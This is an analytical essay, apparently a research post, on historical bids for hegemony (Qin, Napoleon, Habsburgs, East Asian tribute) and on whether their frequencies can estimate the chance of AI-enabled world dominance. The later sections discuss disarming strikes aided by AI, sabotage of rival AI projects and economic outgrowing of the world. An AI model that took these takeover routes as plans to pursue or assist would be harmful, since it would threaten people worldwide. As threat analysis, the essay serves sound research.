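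Europe's challengers sometimes won quickly on the battlefield. Napoleon could defeat a great power in a single campaign, but he could not eliminate Britain or Russia, and either could keep fighting or return to the war later. A coalition remains possible until the challenger has eliminated the last states that could form its core, which may take much longer than winning a single campaign.

### Slow conquerors and unfinished conquests

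A challenger that expands slowly does not always give its rivals more time to respond, because they may also take longer to notice the threat. Qin took territory gradually for decades. Hui contrasts Qin, whose reforms were already familiar to its neighbours, with revolutionary France, whose innovations were so new that they alarmed every other government.

In the model, suppose a coalition takes 4 years to form once its members recognise the threat. If the challenger's share grows at 10% a year and they recognise the threat after one year, the coalition is ready in year 5, slightly too late. It is also slightly too late if the share grows at 2% a year and they take 17 years to recognise the threat, because the coalition is then ready in year 21. Slow growth therefore helps the defenders only if someone tracks how much the challenger's share has grown in total.

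Slow expansion exposes the challenger to incompetent heirs, civil wars and reforms by its rivals. Qin avoided the worst of these problems for more than a century, and it expanded faster once its rivals could no longer match it. Assyria's expansion, however, was interrupted for decades by civil war.

Fast conquerors had trouble keeping what they took more often than slow ones did. Alexander died in 323 BCE without an adult heir, and his generals divided the empire. Most of the conquered peoples did not regain their independence, so the new balance was mainly between Macedonian kings. Napoleon and Hitler each controlled most of continental Europe for only a few years, and neither had made the conquered states reliable before he began losing.

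Cyrus is the clearest exception. He conquered nearly as fast as Alexander, and his successors held most of the territory for two hundred years, although Darius I had to reconquer much of it in 522–521 BCE. Unlike Alexander, Cyrus left a grown son who took over the army and kept expanding the empire.

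## How long hegemonies last and when other states accept them

Hegemony can be common in the historical record because it forms often or because it lasts. A count of successful bids for hegemony measures only how often it forms, so Cyrus and Alexander would each count once, although Persia's dominance lasted far longer than Alexander's.

If hegemonies last H years on average, and the balanced periods between them last B years, the share of time under hegemony is

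H / (H + B)

Over a thousand years, a system with ten 25-year hegemonies spends a quarter of its time under hegemony, as does a system with one 250-year hegemony. A state in the first system faces a new hegemony about once a century but can expect to outlast it, whereas a state that loses its independence in the second may never recover it.

The ancient Near East was closer to the first pattern. Wilkinson assessed the system at ten-year intervals and found one power standing alone at 24 of them. Powers rose to that position at least seven separate times, so the average spell lasted about 34 years or less. In China, several states coexisted for more than four centuries before Qin's conquest, but the Han dynasty that followed Qin ruled for about four hundred years.

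### Measured lifespans

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the areas of large states on historical maps. He defined a state's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. For 78 states that had run their full course, the median duration was 130 years, and only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. Empires did not become more durable over five thousand years, even though they grew much larger.

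Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. His sample was 41 empires from before 600 CE, with a typical lifespan of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found an average of 298 years and a median of 210. In both samples the lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of lasting at least t years is

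P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average lifespan, and the yearly risk of collapse is about 1/τ. The last two columns below assume that this risk is constant:

| Study | Sample | Duration | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting another century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 78 large states | Median 130 years above half of peak size | 0.53% | 59% |
| Arbesman | 41 empires | Average about 220 years | 0.45% | 63% |
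| Ciliberti | 168 empires | Average 298 years | 0.34% | 71% |

At these rates, a conquered people has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing the empire end within 25 years. If the return to balance that Waltz predicts depends on the hegemon's collapse, it may take several generations.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) disagree that age makes no difference, finding that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. Their sample, which Washington State University puts at 324 states, is larger than Ciliberti's. Ciliberti's data pass a standard test for an exponential distribution, but he notes that this does not prove the distribution is exponential. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, a new empire is less likely to collapse than the table implies, and its rivals have less reason to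 wait for it to do so.

Rivals may also get little warning that an empire is about to end. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed near their maximum size until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank somewhat first. Ciliberti estimated size by counting the modern countries each empire covered, a crude measure that would miss the loss of a province inside one modern country.

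Taagepera's figures also give some support to the idea that fast conquests are fragile. He measured how long each state took to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum size and found that the state's duration, in years, was roughly 25 times the square root of this rise time. A state that took 16 years would last about 100 years, and one that took 100 years would last about 250. The correlation is weak, so the formula is a poor guide to any single empire.

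Estimates of how long states last depend on how a dataset defines an ending and which states it includes. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, lists more than 440 states and warns that an end date can mark a full collapse, a change in the form of government or a new dynasty. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. *Cliopatria*, a digital atlas by Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025), includes few states that lasted less than 50 years, so an average duration calculated from it would leave out most conquests that failed quickly.

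These studies measure how long empires lasted, not how long they were hegemons. Ciliberti's sample gives Venice a lifespan of over a thousand years, though Venice never dominated Europe. An empire can also lose its hegemony and survive as one great power among several. The lifespans are therefore probably longer than the periods of hegemony within them, at least where a change of dynasty does not count as the end of an empire.

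### Reunification after Qin

The First Emperor died in 210 BCE. Conscripts revolted the next year, and the revolt soon spread across the former kingdoms. Rebels revived all six states that Qin had conquered. After Qin surrendered, the rebel general Xiang Yu divided the country among eighteen kings and called himself hegemon-king.

Xiang Yu's division of the empire into eighteen kingdoms could have restored the old system of rival states, but it lasted only four years. Liu Bang, one of the eighteen kings, took over Qin's homeland in the west and used its grain and conscripts to fight Xiang Yu. His chief administrator had reportedly saved Qin's maps and population registers when the capital fell. Liu Bang won in 202 BCE and founded the Han dynasty, but he had to leave much of the east to allied kings, and his successors took decades to bring those kingdoms under control. Qin's dynasty failed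 quickly, but its administration helped another ruler reunify the country.

Later unifications of China were not automatic. The country was divided for most of the period from 220 CE to 589, when the Sui dynasty reunified it. Taagepera estimates that the main Chinese state shrank from 4.1 million square kilometres in 860 to about 0.5 million in 947, then recovered to 3.1 million by 980 under the Song.

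Europe had no comparable recovery after Rome lost its western provinces in the fifth century. The Roman empire had covered about five million square kilometres at its height. Charlemagne's covered 1.2 million when he died in 814, and after his grandsons divided it in 843, the largest part covered only 0.35 million.

### Scheidel's explanation for Europe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that this failure to rebuild an empire had immediate and deeper causes. Rome's Germanic successors increasingly gave their soldiers land instead of wages, and the tax system decayed. Kings then depended on landowners who could refuse to fight. In northern China, by contrast, foreign conquerors kept or rebuilt the systems for registering and taxing households, so a successful ruler could pay for further conquest.

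Scheidel's deeper causes include geography. Mountains and seas divide Europe, while northern China has a large, productive plain. China also bordered the Eurasian steppe, the grassland from which mounted nomads raided farming states. Defending against them favoured large armies and states, and most of the dynasties that unified China came from the north. Much of Europe was too far from the steppe to face the same pressure. Scheidel also concludes that none of the later rulers he considers, including Charlemagne, Charles V and Napoleon, was likely to restore an empire.

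One objection is that Rome conquered the same mountains and coasts. Scheidel replies that Rome was an exception because it controlled the Mediterranean and faced unusually weak neighbours to its west. This is plausible, but it implies that Rome's rise depended more on circumstances than on terrain.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman points out that China is more mountainous than Europe. The location of the mountains may be what matters. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, simulates competing states on a map of Eurasia. It finds that either terrain or the location of productive farmland is enough on its own to produce a united China and a divided Europe. The two causes are hard to separate because both favour northern China.

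The steppe is an even less certain cause. Invaders from the north helped break up China in the fourth century and again in 1127, when the Jurchen captured the Song capital. The Ming dynasty, which expelled the Mongols in 1368, came from the south. A nomadic threat could therefore unite or divide a country, and Scheidel's theory needs to explain when each happens.

Ideas also helped rulers who wanted to reunify China. Rival dynasties usually each claimed the whole empire, so few of them treated division as permanent, whereas European kings claimed sovereignty within their own realms. A claim to rule everyone can make surrender to the winner easier to justify, although it does not win battles. Taagepera gives a similar example from Central Asia, where rulers in the 1400s still based their right to rule on descent from Genghis Khan, long after his empire had broken up.

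### Tribute and rank in East Asia

Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to his position, can also help a hegemony last. The political scientist David Kang argues that Korea, Vietnam and, to a lesser degree, Japan accepted China's higher rank, and that this acceptance kept the peace. He wrote the chapter on East Asia from 1300 to 1900 in the volume edited by Kaufman and colleagues, and developed his argument in *East Asia Before the West* (2010).

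A tributary king sent envoys to the Chinese emperor with gifts and a letter in the proper humble form. The emperor sent back gifts, often of greater value, and allowed the envoys to trade. When a new king took the throne, the emperor confirmed him with a patent and a seal. This investiture could strengthen the king against rivals at home, and China normally left him to govern his country and conduct most of his own diplomacy.

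The arrangement cost both sides little, since China collected little from its tributaries but did not have to garrison them. Trade did not always require tribute. Tables in Kang's chapter record Chinese ships visiting Japan from 1641 to 1683, and Japanese silver exports, during a period when Japan sent no tribute missions.

Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. In the first, Ming China annexed Vietnam in 1407 and lost it to a rebellion twenty years later. The rebel leader, Le Loi, then sought recognition from the Ming emperor. Vietnam paid tribute partly to make peace with a neighbour that might invade again.

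The second war began in 1592. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had recently unified Japan, wanted to conquer China and demanded passage through Korea. When the Koreans refused, he landed about 158,000 men and took Seoul within three weeks. Korean ships attacked his supply lines, and a Chinese army retook Pyongyang early in 1593. During peace talks, the Ming offered to invest Hideyoshi as king of Japan but did not offer the territory and trade he wanted. He attacked again in 1597, and his army withdrew after his death the following year.

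Kang treats Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea as an exception in a long peace. China did protect a loyal tributary at great cost, as Kang's theory would predict. But Hideyoshi did not respect China's rank, and it took Chinese and Korean forces to stop him. The war shows that a strong, newly unified state could reject the hierarchy, so the hierarchy still depended partly on China's ability to defend it.

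### Acceptance, weakness or selective attention

Size alone might explain why Korea and Vietnam rarely challenged China. The estimates Taagepera uses put 37% of the world's population within the territory of modern China in 1800. A coalition of China's closest tributaries could not have matched it. In Fiammenghi's terms, China was past the second threshold, so accommodating it made sense whether or not other states thought its rank was legitimate.

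Korean decisions suggest that Korea deferred to China partly because it was weaker and partly because it accepted Chinese hegemony. In 1388 the Korean government ordered General Yi Seong-gye to attack Ming territory. He objected that a small state should not attack a large one. He also argued that summer was a bad time to fight, that rain would damage the bows and that Japanese pirates would exploit the army's absence. He turned his army around, seized power and founded a dynasty that sought Ming investiture.

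The change of dynasty in China is a better test of whether tributaries accepted their rank. The Manchus, a people who lived north-east of China, invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636 and forced its king to transfer his allegiance from the Ming to them. They then conquered China and ruled it as the Qing dynasty. Many Korean officials considered them barbarians, and in 1704, sixty years after the Ming had lost Beijing, the Korean court built an altar to honour Ming emperors. Korea nevertheless sent tribute to the Qing and stayed at peace with them. Its loyalty to the Ming went beyond fear, whereas it first obeyed the Qing because they had defeated it. Korea was at peace with both dynasties, so peace alone is not proof that a tributary accepted its rank.

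Kang's count of wars also depends on which states and conflicts it includes. It leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea, which took place before the Manchus ruled China, and a Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788. Most importantly, it leaves out wars with steppe powers. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in 1449 and raided the outskirts of Beijing in 1550, and the Qing destroyed the Zunghar state of Central Asia in the 1750s. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, note that steppe powers such as the Xiongnu and the Mongols sometimes extracted tribute from China, reversing the usual direction.

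Kang recognises this violence and attributes the difference to culture. Korea, Vietnam and Japan shared Chinese writing and Confucian ideas about rank, which the nomads largely rejected. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang disputes this in *Harmony and War* (2011), arguing that Chinese rulers used force when they were strong and compromised when they were weak. Kang's explanation is persuasive for Korea's unusually close relationship with the Ming. It is much weaker for East Asia as a whole, because the states he chose to compare are the ones that fit it best.

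### What counts as a failure to balance

Scholars can classify the same tributary state in opposite ways. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, dates a conquest from the start of uninterrupted tributary status, so his later tables count Korea, Burma, Nepal and part of Vietnam as Qing territory. Kang treats Korea and Vietnam as self-governing states at peace with China. Doyle's definition requires evidence that China controlled their foreign policy, and it did so much more at some times than at others.

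A state that does not expect conquest has less reason to resist. In the model of three threatened states, independence was worth 10 and fighting subtracted 4, so even certain victory was worth only 6. If a state that pays tribute keeps its independence with probability q, submission is worth 10q, which is better than fighting when q is above 60%. If the tribute costs 1, q must be above 70%. The state may then reasonably decline to join a coalition even when the coalition would win. Similar reasoning may explain why great powers often accepted leading sea powers.

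If Korea saw the Ming as a protector, its failure to seek allies against them is only weak evidence against Levy's claim about how states behave, because that claim covers only states that perceive a threat. It is still evidence against the claim that hegemonies do not form. A defender of the theory could misuse this distinction by labelling every failure to resist as acceptance, so researchers need separate evidence of what a government feared, such as where it placed its defences. Before 1592 Korea prepared mainly for Jurchen raids and Japanese pirates, and it had no comparable defences against a Ming army.

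The expectation of being left alone can also be wrong, as it was for Han and Wei when they gave up land to Qin.

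## Whether these cases can serve as base rates for AI-enabled dominance

No country has yet used AI to dominate the others, so estimates of whether the rest could stop such an attempt have to rely on other cases. One starting point is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a reference class of past cases. If one in five past bids for hegemony succeeded, an analyst might start at 20% for a bid that relies on AI, then adjust for whatever makes AI different. The starting figure helps only if the past bids resemble the new one in the ways that determined their outcomes.

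### Decisive strategic advantage

This kind of dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has this advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the actor can sustain its position indefinitely.

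Rome and every other hegemon in the historical cases would fail both tests. Rome never controlled Parthia, and its empire eventually fell. The historical frequencies therefore measure how often states achieved ordinary hegemony, which is easier to achieve than what Bostrom described. The requirements for dominance also change over time. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating other states may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

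By definition, nobody can stop a state that already has a decisive advantage. History can be relevant only to the earlier stage, when one state is ahead and the others still have some means of stopping it.

Several writers on AI have argued from history, usually from one kind of episode. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improves gradually. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, drew on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, but warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

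Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, prefer a nuclear comparison, in which rivals deter one another. A review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), explains that this comparison appeals because nuclear weapons are an earlier technology that forced governments to rethink strategy under the threat of catastrophe. But AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. The choice of precedent largely determines the answer. The conquistadors suggest that a small lead can bring domination, the Industrial Revolution suggests that a large lead can last for generations, and the Cold War suggests that no lead is safe to use.

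### How the choice of cases sets the estimate

Counting cases is an improvement on picking one. A simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of successes in n past cases. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before seeing any cases all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the average of the remaining plausible values is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that an outcome which has never happened does not get a probability of zero.

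| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in modern Europe | 6 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Bids in ancient China | 7 | 1 | 22% |
| Both together | 13 | 1 | 13% |
| The eleven bids from Cyrus to Hitler | 11 | 5 | 46% |
| Seven mostly ancient systems, if five ended in hegemony | 7 | 5 | 67% |
| The same systems, if all seven did | 7 | 7 | 89% |

Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, and revolutionary and Napoleonic France each made one of the six European bids, and Germany made two. The last two rows use the systems that Kaufman and his co-editors studied. How many systems ended in hegemony depends on the date a historian chooses as the end of each one. Greece, for instance, had escaped Persia in 479 BCE but was under Macedonian control by 338.

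The estimates also apply to different questions. The first two rows give the chance that the next bid succeeds. Over the next three bids, the same rule would put the chance of at least one success at 30% on the European record and 49% on the Chinese one. An estimate of the risk from the next AI project should therefore use a different figure from an estimate of the risk over the next century.

### Why few and linked cases tell so little

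Under the rule's own assumptions, the middle 90% of the distribution of success rates runs from about 1% to 35% for Europe and from 5% to 47% for China. These ranges overlap too much to conclude from the counts that bids were more likely to succeed in China.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the bids as independent. Philip II inherited much of his father's position and many of his enemies, and Germany fought largely the same coalition twice. If the European record amounts to three cases (the Habsburgs, France and Germany), the rule gives 20%. If it amounts to one case, because the same geography and the same sea powers decided every outcome, the estimate falls only to 33% from the 50% that the rule gives with no evidence.

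In China the bids for hegemony affected each other more directly. The war of 284 BCE stopped Qi's bid but also removed Qi as the state best placed to stop Qin, which made Qin's later success more likely.

Selection distorts the Chinese figure too. Conquest usually ends a system, so any system that scholars study because it ended in an empire must contain at least one success. Excluding Qin's winning bid for this reason leaves six failures, which give an estimate of 12.5%, the same as Europe's. Excluding it overcorrects, because Qin did win, but this one case accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates.

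### Conquest across a technological gap

The bids for hegemony in Europe and China were mostly contests between states with similar technology. If AI opens a much wider gap, colonial conquest might be a better reference class.

Spain destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires within about fifteen years of Cortés's landing in 1519. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. But the Inca had just fought a civil war, and Pizarro, like Cortés, benefited from local allies and Old World diseases. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had no help from disease when he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he captured ports, not the interior.

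These cases come to mind because the invaders won, but Europeans did not always succeed. Morocco destroyed a Portuguese army in 1578, Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896, and Japan escaped colonisation partly by copying Western industry and weapons. It is also unclear what should count as one case, since the conquest of India could be one or several dozen. Still, Europeans eventually ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, so nearly any method of counting would probably give a higher success rate than for bids for hegemony within Europe.

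The colonial powers dominated societies that lacked their weapons and ships, but they did not dominate one another. Colonial conquest is therefore evidence about what a leader could do to countries far behind it, while the European bids for hegemony are evidence about what it could do to countries close behind. Using either set of cases as the base rate for AI assumes an answer to the main question, which is how far ahead the leader will be.

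*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's systems, but perhaps not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, and it also had the world's largest economy. But it did not gain control of Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet Union backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that summer.

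The American nuclear monopoly may not have led to dominance because it was weaker than it looked. In 1947 the United States had at most a few dozen bombs and few aircraft that could carry them, and the Soviet army could have retaliated by invading western Europe. American leaders may also not have wanted to start a war to prevent a Soviet bomb. If so, the episode is evidence of restraint by a leading state and only weak evidence about whether others could have resisted a real attempt. Counting it as one failed bid under Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bid a (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%, chance of success, which mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

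The case is more informative about emulation. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy of it. Shortly after the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts who did not yet know about it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A leader can be wrong by several years about how long its advantage will last.

### Nuclear weapons, world scope and nationalism

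The historical frequencies probably overstate the chance of conquest for the nine states that now have nuclear weapons. In the model of three threatened states, each needed a partner to stop the stronger state. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities needs no partner, so it has less to fear from the buck-passing and separate peaces that helped Qin.

This adjustment would disappear if AI let one state disarm the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the case that it could. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Cyberattacks might disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre raised a similar concern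 with the US Senate, under the heading of "wonder weapons". Mitre's example was a first cyber strike so effective that the victim could not retaliate with a cyberattack, though it would still have its missiles.

A disarming attack has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 98% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, four warheads get through on average, and the attacker has less than a 2% chance of stopping them all. But the chances could be far from independent if a single flaw in the rival's command system let the attacker stop many warheads at once, which is why cyber weapons feature so often in these arguments.

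Rivals might also act before the leader is ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This would be a new form of balancing, because one frightened state could do it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid domination.

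Sabotage still requires a government to recognise the danger in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so states are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. The same uncertainty could lead a government to attack a project that posed no threat. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI is the most dangerous.

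The state system is now worldwide, which could make hegemony more or less likely. A would-be hegemon has to dominate far more people and territory than Qin did, but its opponents cannot get help from a power outside the system, as European coalitions did from the United States.

Nationalism should make conquests harder to keep, because it makes revolts more likely and harder to suppress. Kaufman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jackson, who thinks nationalist feeling and international support for self-determination were critical in ending Europe's colonial empires. Automated surveillance and weapons might make revolts easier to suppress and lower the cost of garrisons and officials. They would also make a conqueror less dependent on soldiers who can mutiny, as Philip II's did. Past rebellions are a poor guide to how far automation would offset the effects of nationalism.

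### Growth without conquest

Most conquerors in farming societies had to take land to become stronger. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks whether a country could instead outgrow the rest of the world. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. An economy with AGI could use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. Forethought represents this with the equation

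Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose a leader starts at 60 and everyone else together starts at 40, with k at 0.001 per year. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%. After ten years the leader's share of the total has risen from 60% to 69%, and after fifteen years it is 86%.

If the other countries trade freely with each other, they grow as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar gain would bring the United States to about 70%. (The present ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3. Multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more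 than half.

Forethought considers several obstacles:

- No country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third, because advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries.
- Followers can copy technology. A leader would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.
- A winning bloc might split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

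Forethought thinks the second obstacle is the most serious and concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. Its analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention, so it does not estimate whether other states would balance against the leader.

There are historical reasons to doubt that rivals would unite in time against a state that gained its lead through AI. Economic growth gives rivals no invasion to oppose, just as Charles V's inheritance of his territories did not. Great powers also seldom formed coalitions against leading sea powers, which were also rich trading states. Even so, Britain's industrial lead never let it control French or Russian policy. But Britain is a poor guide to a state producing 86% of the world's output, a share no past great power has come close to.

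In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware. In the model, better technology encourages wider use, wider use improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. In simulations with a wide range of assumptions, either copying and the slow pace of investment closed the gap, or the feedback was strong enough for even a modest lead to grow into extreme dominance. Deployment and reinvestment could produce this dominance without AI improving itself.

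If Sytsma is right, an average over past cases could be badly misleading because it would mix two kinds of system that behave in opposite ways. The study also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. But the model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can control it, so it shows what could happen under conditions that favour the leader.

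The leader in AI may be a company rather than a state. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and one of them, OpenAI, has published a paper on how AI will affect the balance of power (Pruet, Makanju et al., *AI and International Security*, 2026). A company that sells to many countries spreads its technology, which should help followers. It could also gain power that its government does not control, as the East India Company did for a time.

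Forethought thinks it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines doubles them every month for nine months and ends with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, the company would have less than $2 trillion after the same nine months. Its own government would have strong reasons to step in.

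### How far behind the followers are

Followers currently copy AI quickly compared with the historical cases. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared closed models, which a developer keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed closed models by four months on average. A stricter test for having caught up put the lag at six months. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

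In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on tests of hacking skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The best open model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks, but only one nearly seven months older on a long simulated attack. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Later in July, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that this new Chinese model was still significantly below the latest closed models.

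The gap between countries is somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. According to a more recent Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the lag could reach nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If they do depend on it, or on American chips, the United States can slow their efforts to catch up, which Wei could not do when Qin copied its reforms.

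All of these figures measure test scores, and the true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may prepare their models for well-known tests, and the leading companies do not always release their best systems.

A country's lag in test scores also doesn't measure its lag in power. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, but the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power for AI. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power, the United States could still run about sixteen times as many copies. A post about Sytsma's study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that countries can converge in what their best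 models can do without converging economically.

The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in capability. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lag leaves the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed, so they would not speed up with the leader's research. At a hundred times the normal pace of progress, a six-month delay would equal fifty years of normal progress.

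But a state can be behind in AI and still be safe. Its nuclear missiles work without the best models, and better AI cannot instantly produce more ships or factories. This is one reason nobody has established how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

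### Whether to use the record at all

The best reason to use historical frequencies is that people will argue from history anyway, and counting cases at least requires them to include the failures. Someone who has read only about Cortés may think a small lead is usually enough. The six failed European bids help correct that impression, and Qin's success helps correct the assumption that a coalition will always form in time.

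The main argument against using these cases as base rates extends Kaufman and colleagues' point that European evidence cannot confirm balance-of-power theory elsewhere. Evidence from ancient China is limited in the same way when applied to AI. A frequency can carry over to a new case only if the conditions that produced it do too, and nuclear weapons, automated labour and worldwide supply chains had no close equivalent in 284 BCE.

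The adjustments for such differences are also larger than the differences between the base rates. The European rate of 12.5% is odds of 1 to 7, and the Chinese rate of 22% is odds of 2 to 7, so choosing China instead of Europe only doubles the odds. An analyst who starts from the European rate and thinks nuclear weapons cut the odds of success to a tenth gets 1.4%. Another who starts from the same rate but thinks AI will defeat nuclear deterrence and raise the odds tenfold gets 59%. Almost all of their disagreement comes from judgements about technology that can't be settled from the historical record.

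The record is more useful as a source of mechanisms to look for:

| What mattered in past cases | What to check for AI |
|---|---|
| Qin's rivals took decades to agree that it was the main threat | Whether governments can measure each other's AI and computing power |
| States copied Qin's reforms only after heavy losses | Whether followers catch up in chips and practical use as well as test scores |
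| Conquered land paid for the next conquest | Whether profits and faster research widen the leader's advantage |
| Bribes and separate peaces divided coalitions | Whether a leader can win over other states by offering access to its AI |
| Britain and Russia remained beyond Napoleon's reach | Whether rivals' nuclear forces and data centres could survive an attack |
| Assemblies and unpaid soldiers limited the Habsburgs | Whether companies, legislatures or armed forces could refuse to cooperate |

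Sytsma recommends tracking similar indicators, including how fast companies deploy AI and how much they invest in hardware. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes judging the plausibility of each possible route to dominance separately, so that routes as different as a cyberattack and decades of economic growth are not averaged together.

Historians infer the mechanisms from the same few wars as the frequencies, so they may have some of the mechanisms wrong. But new evidence about the mechanisms arrives much faster, because researchers can measure computing power and the speed of copying several times a year, while another bid for hegemony may be decades away.
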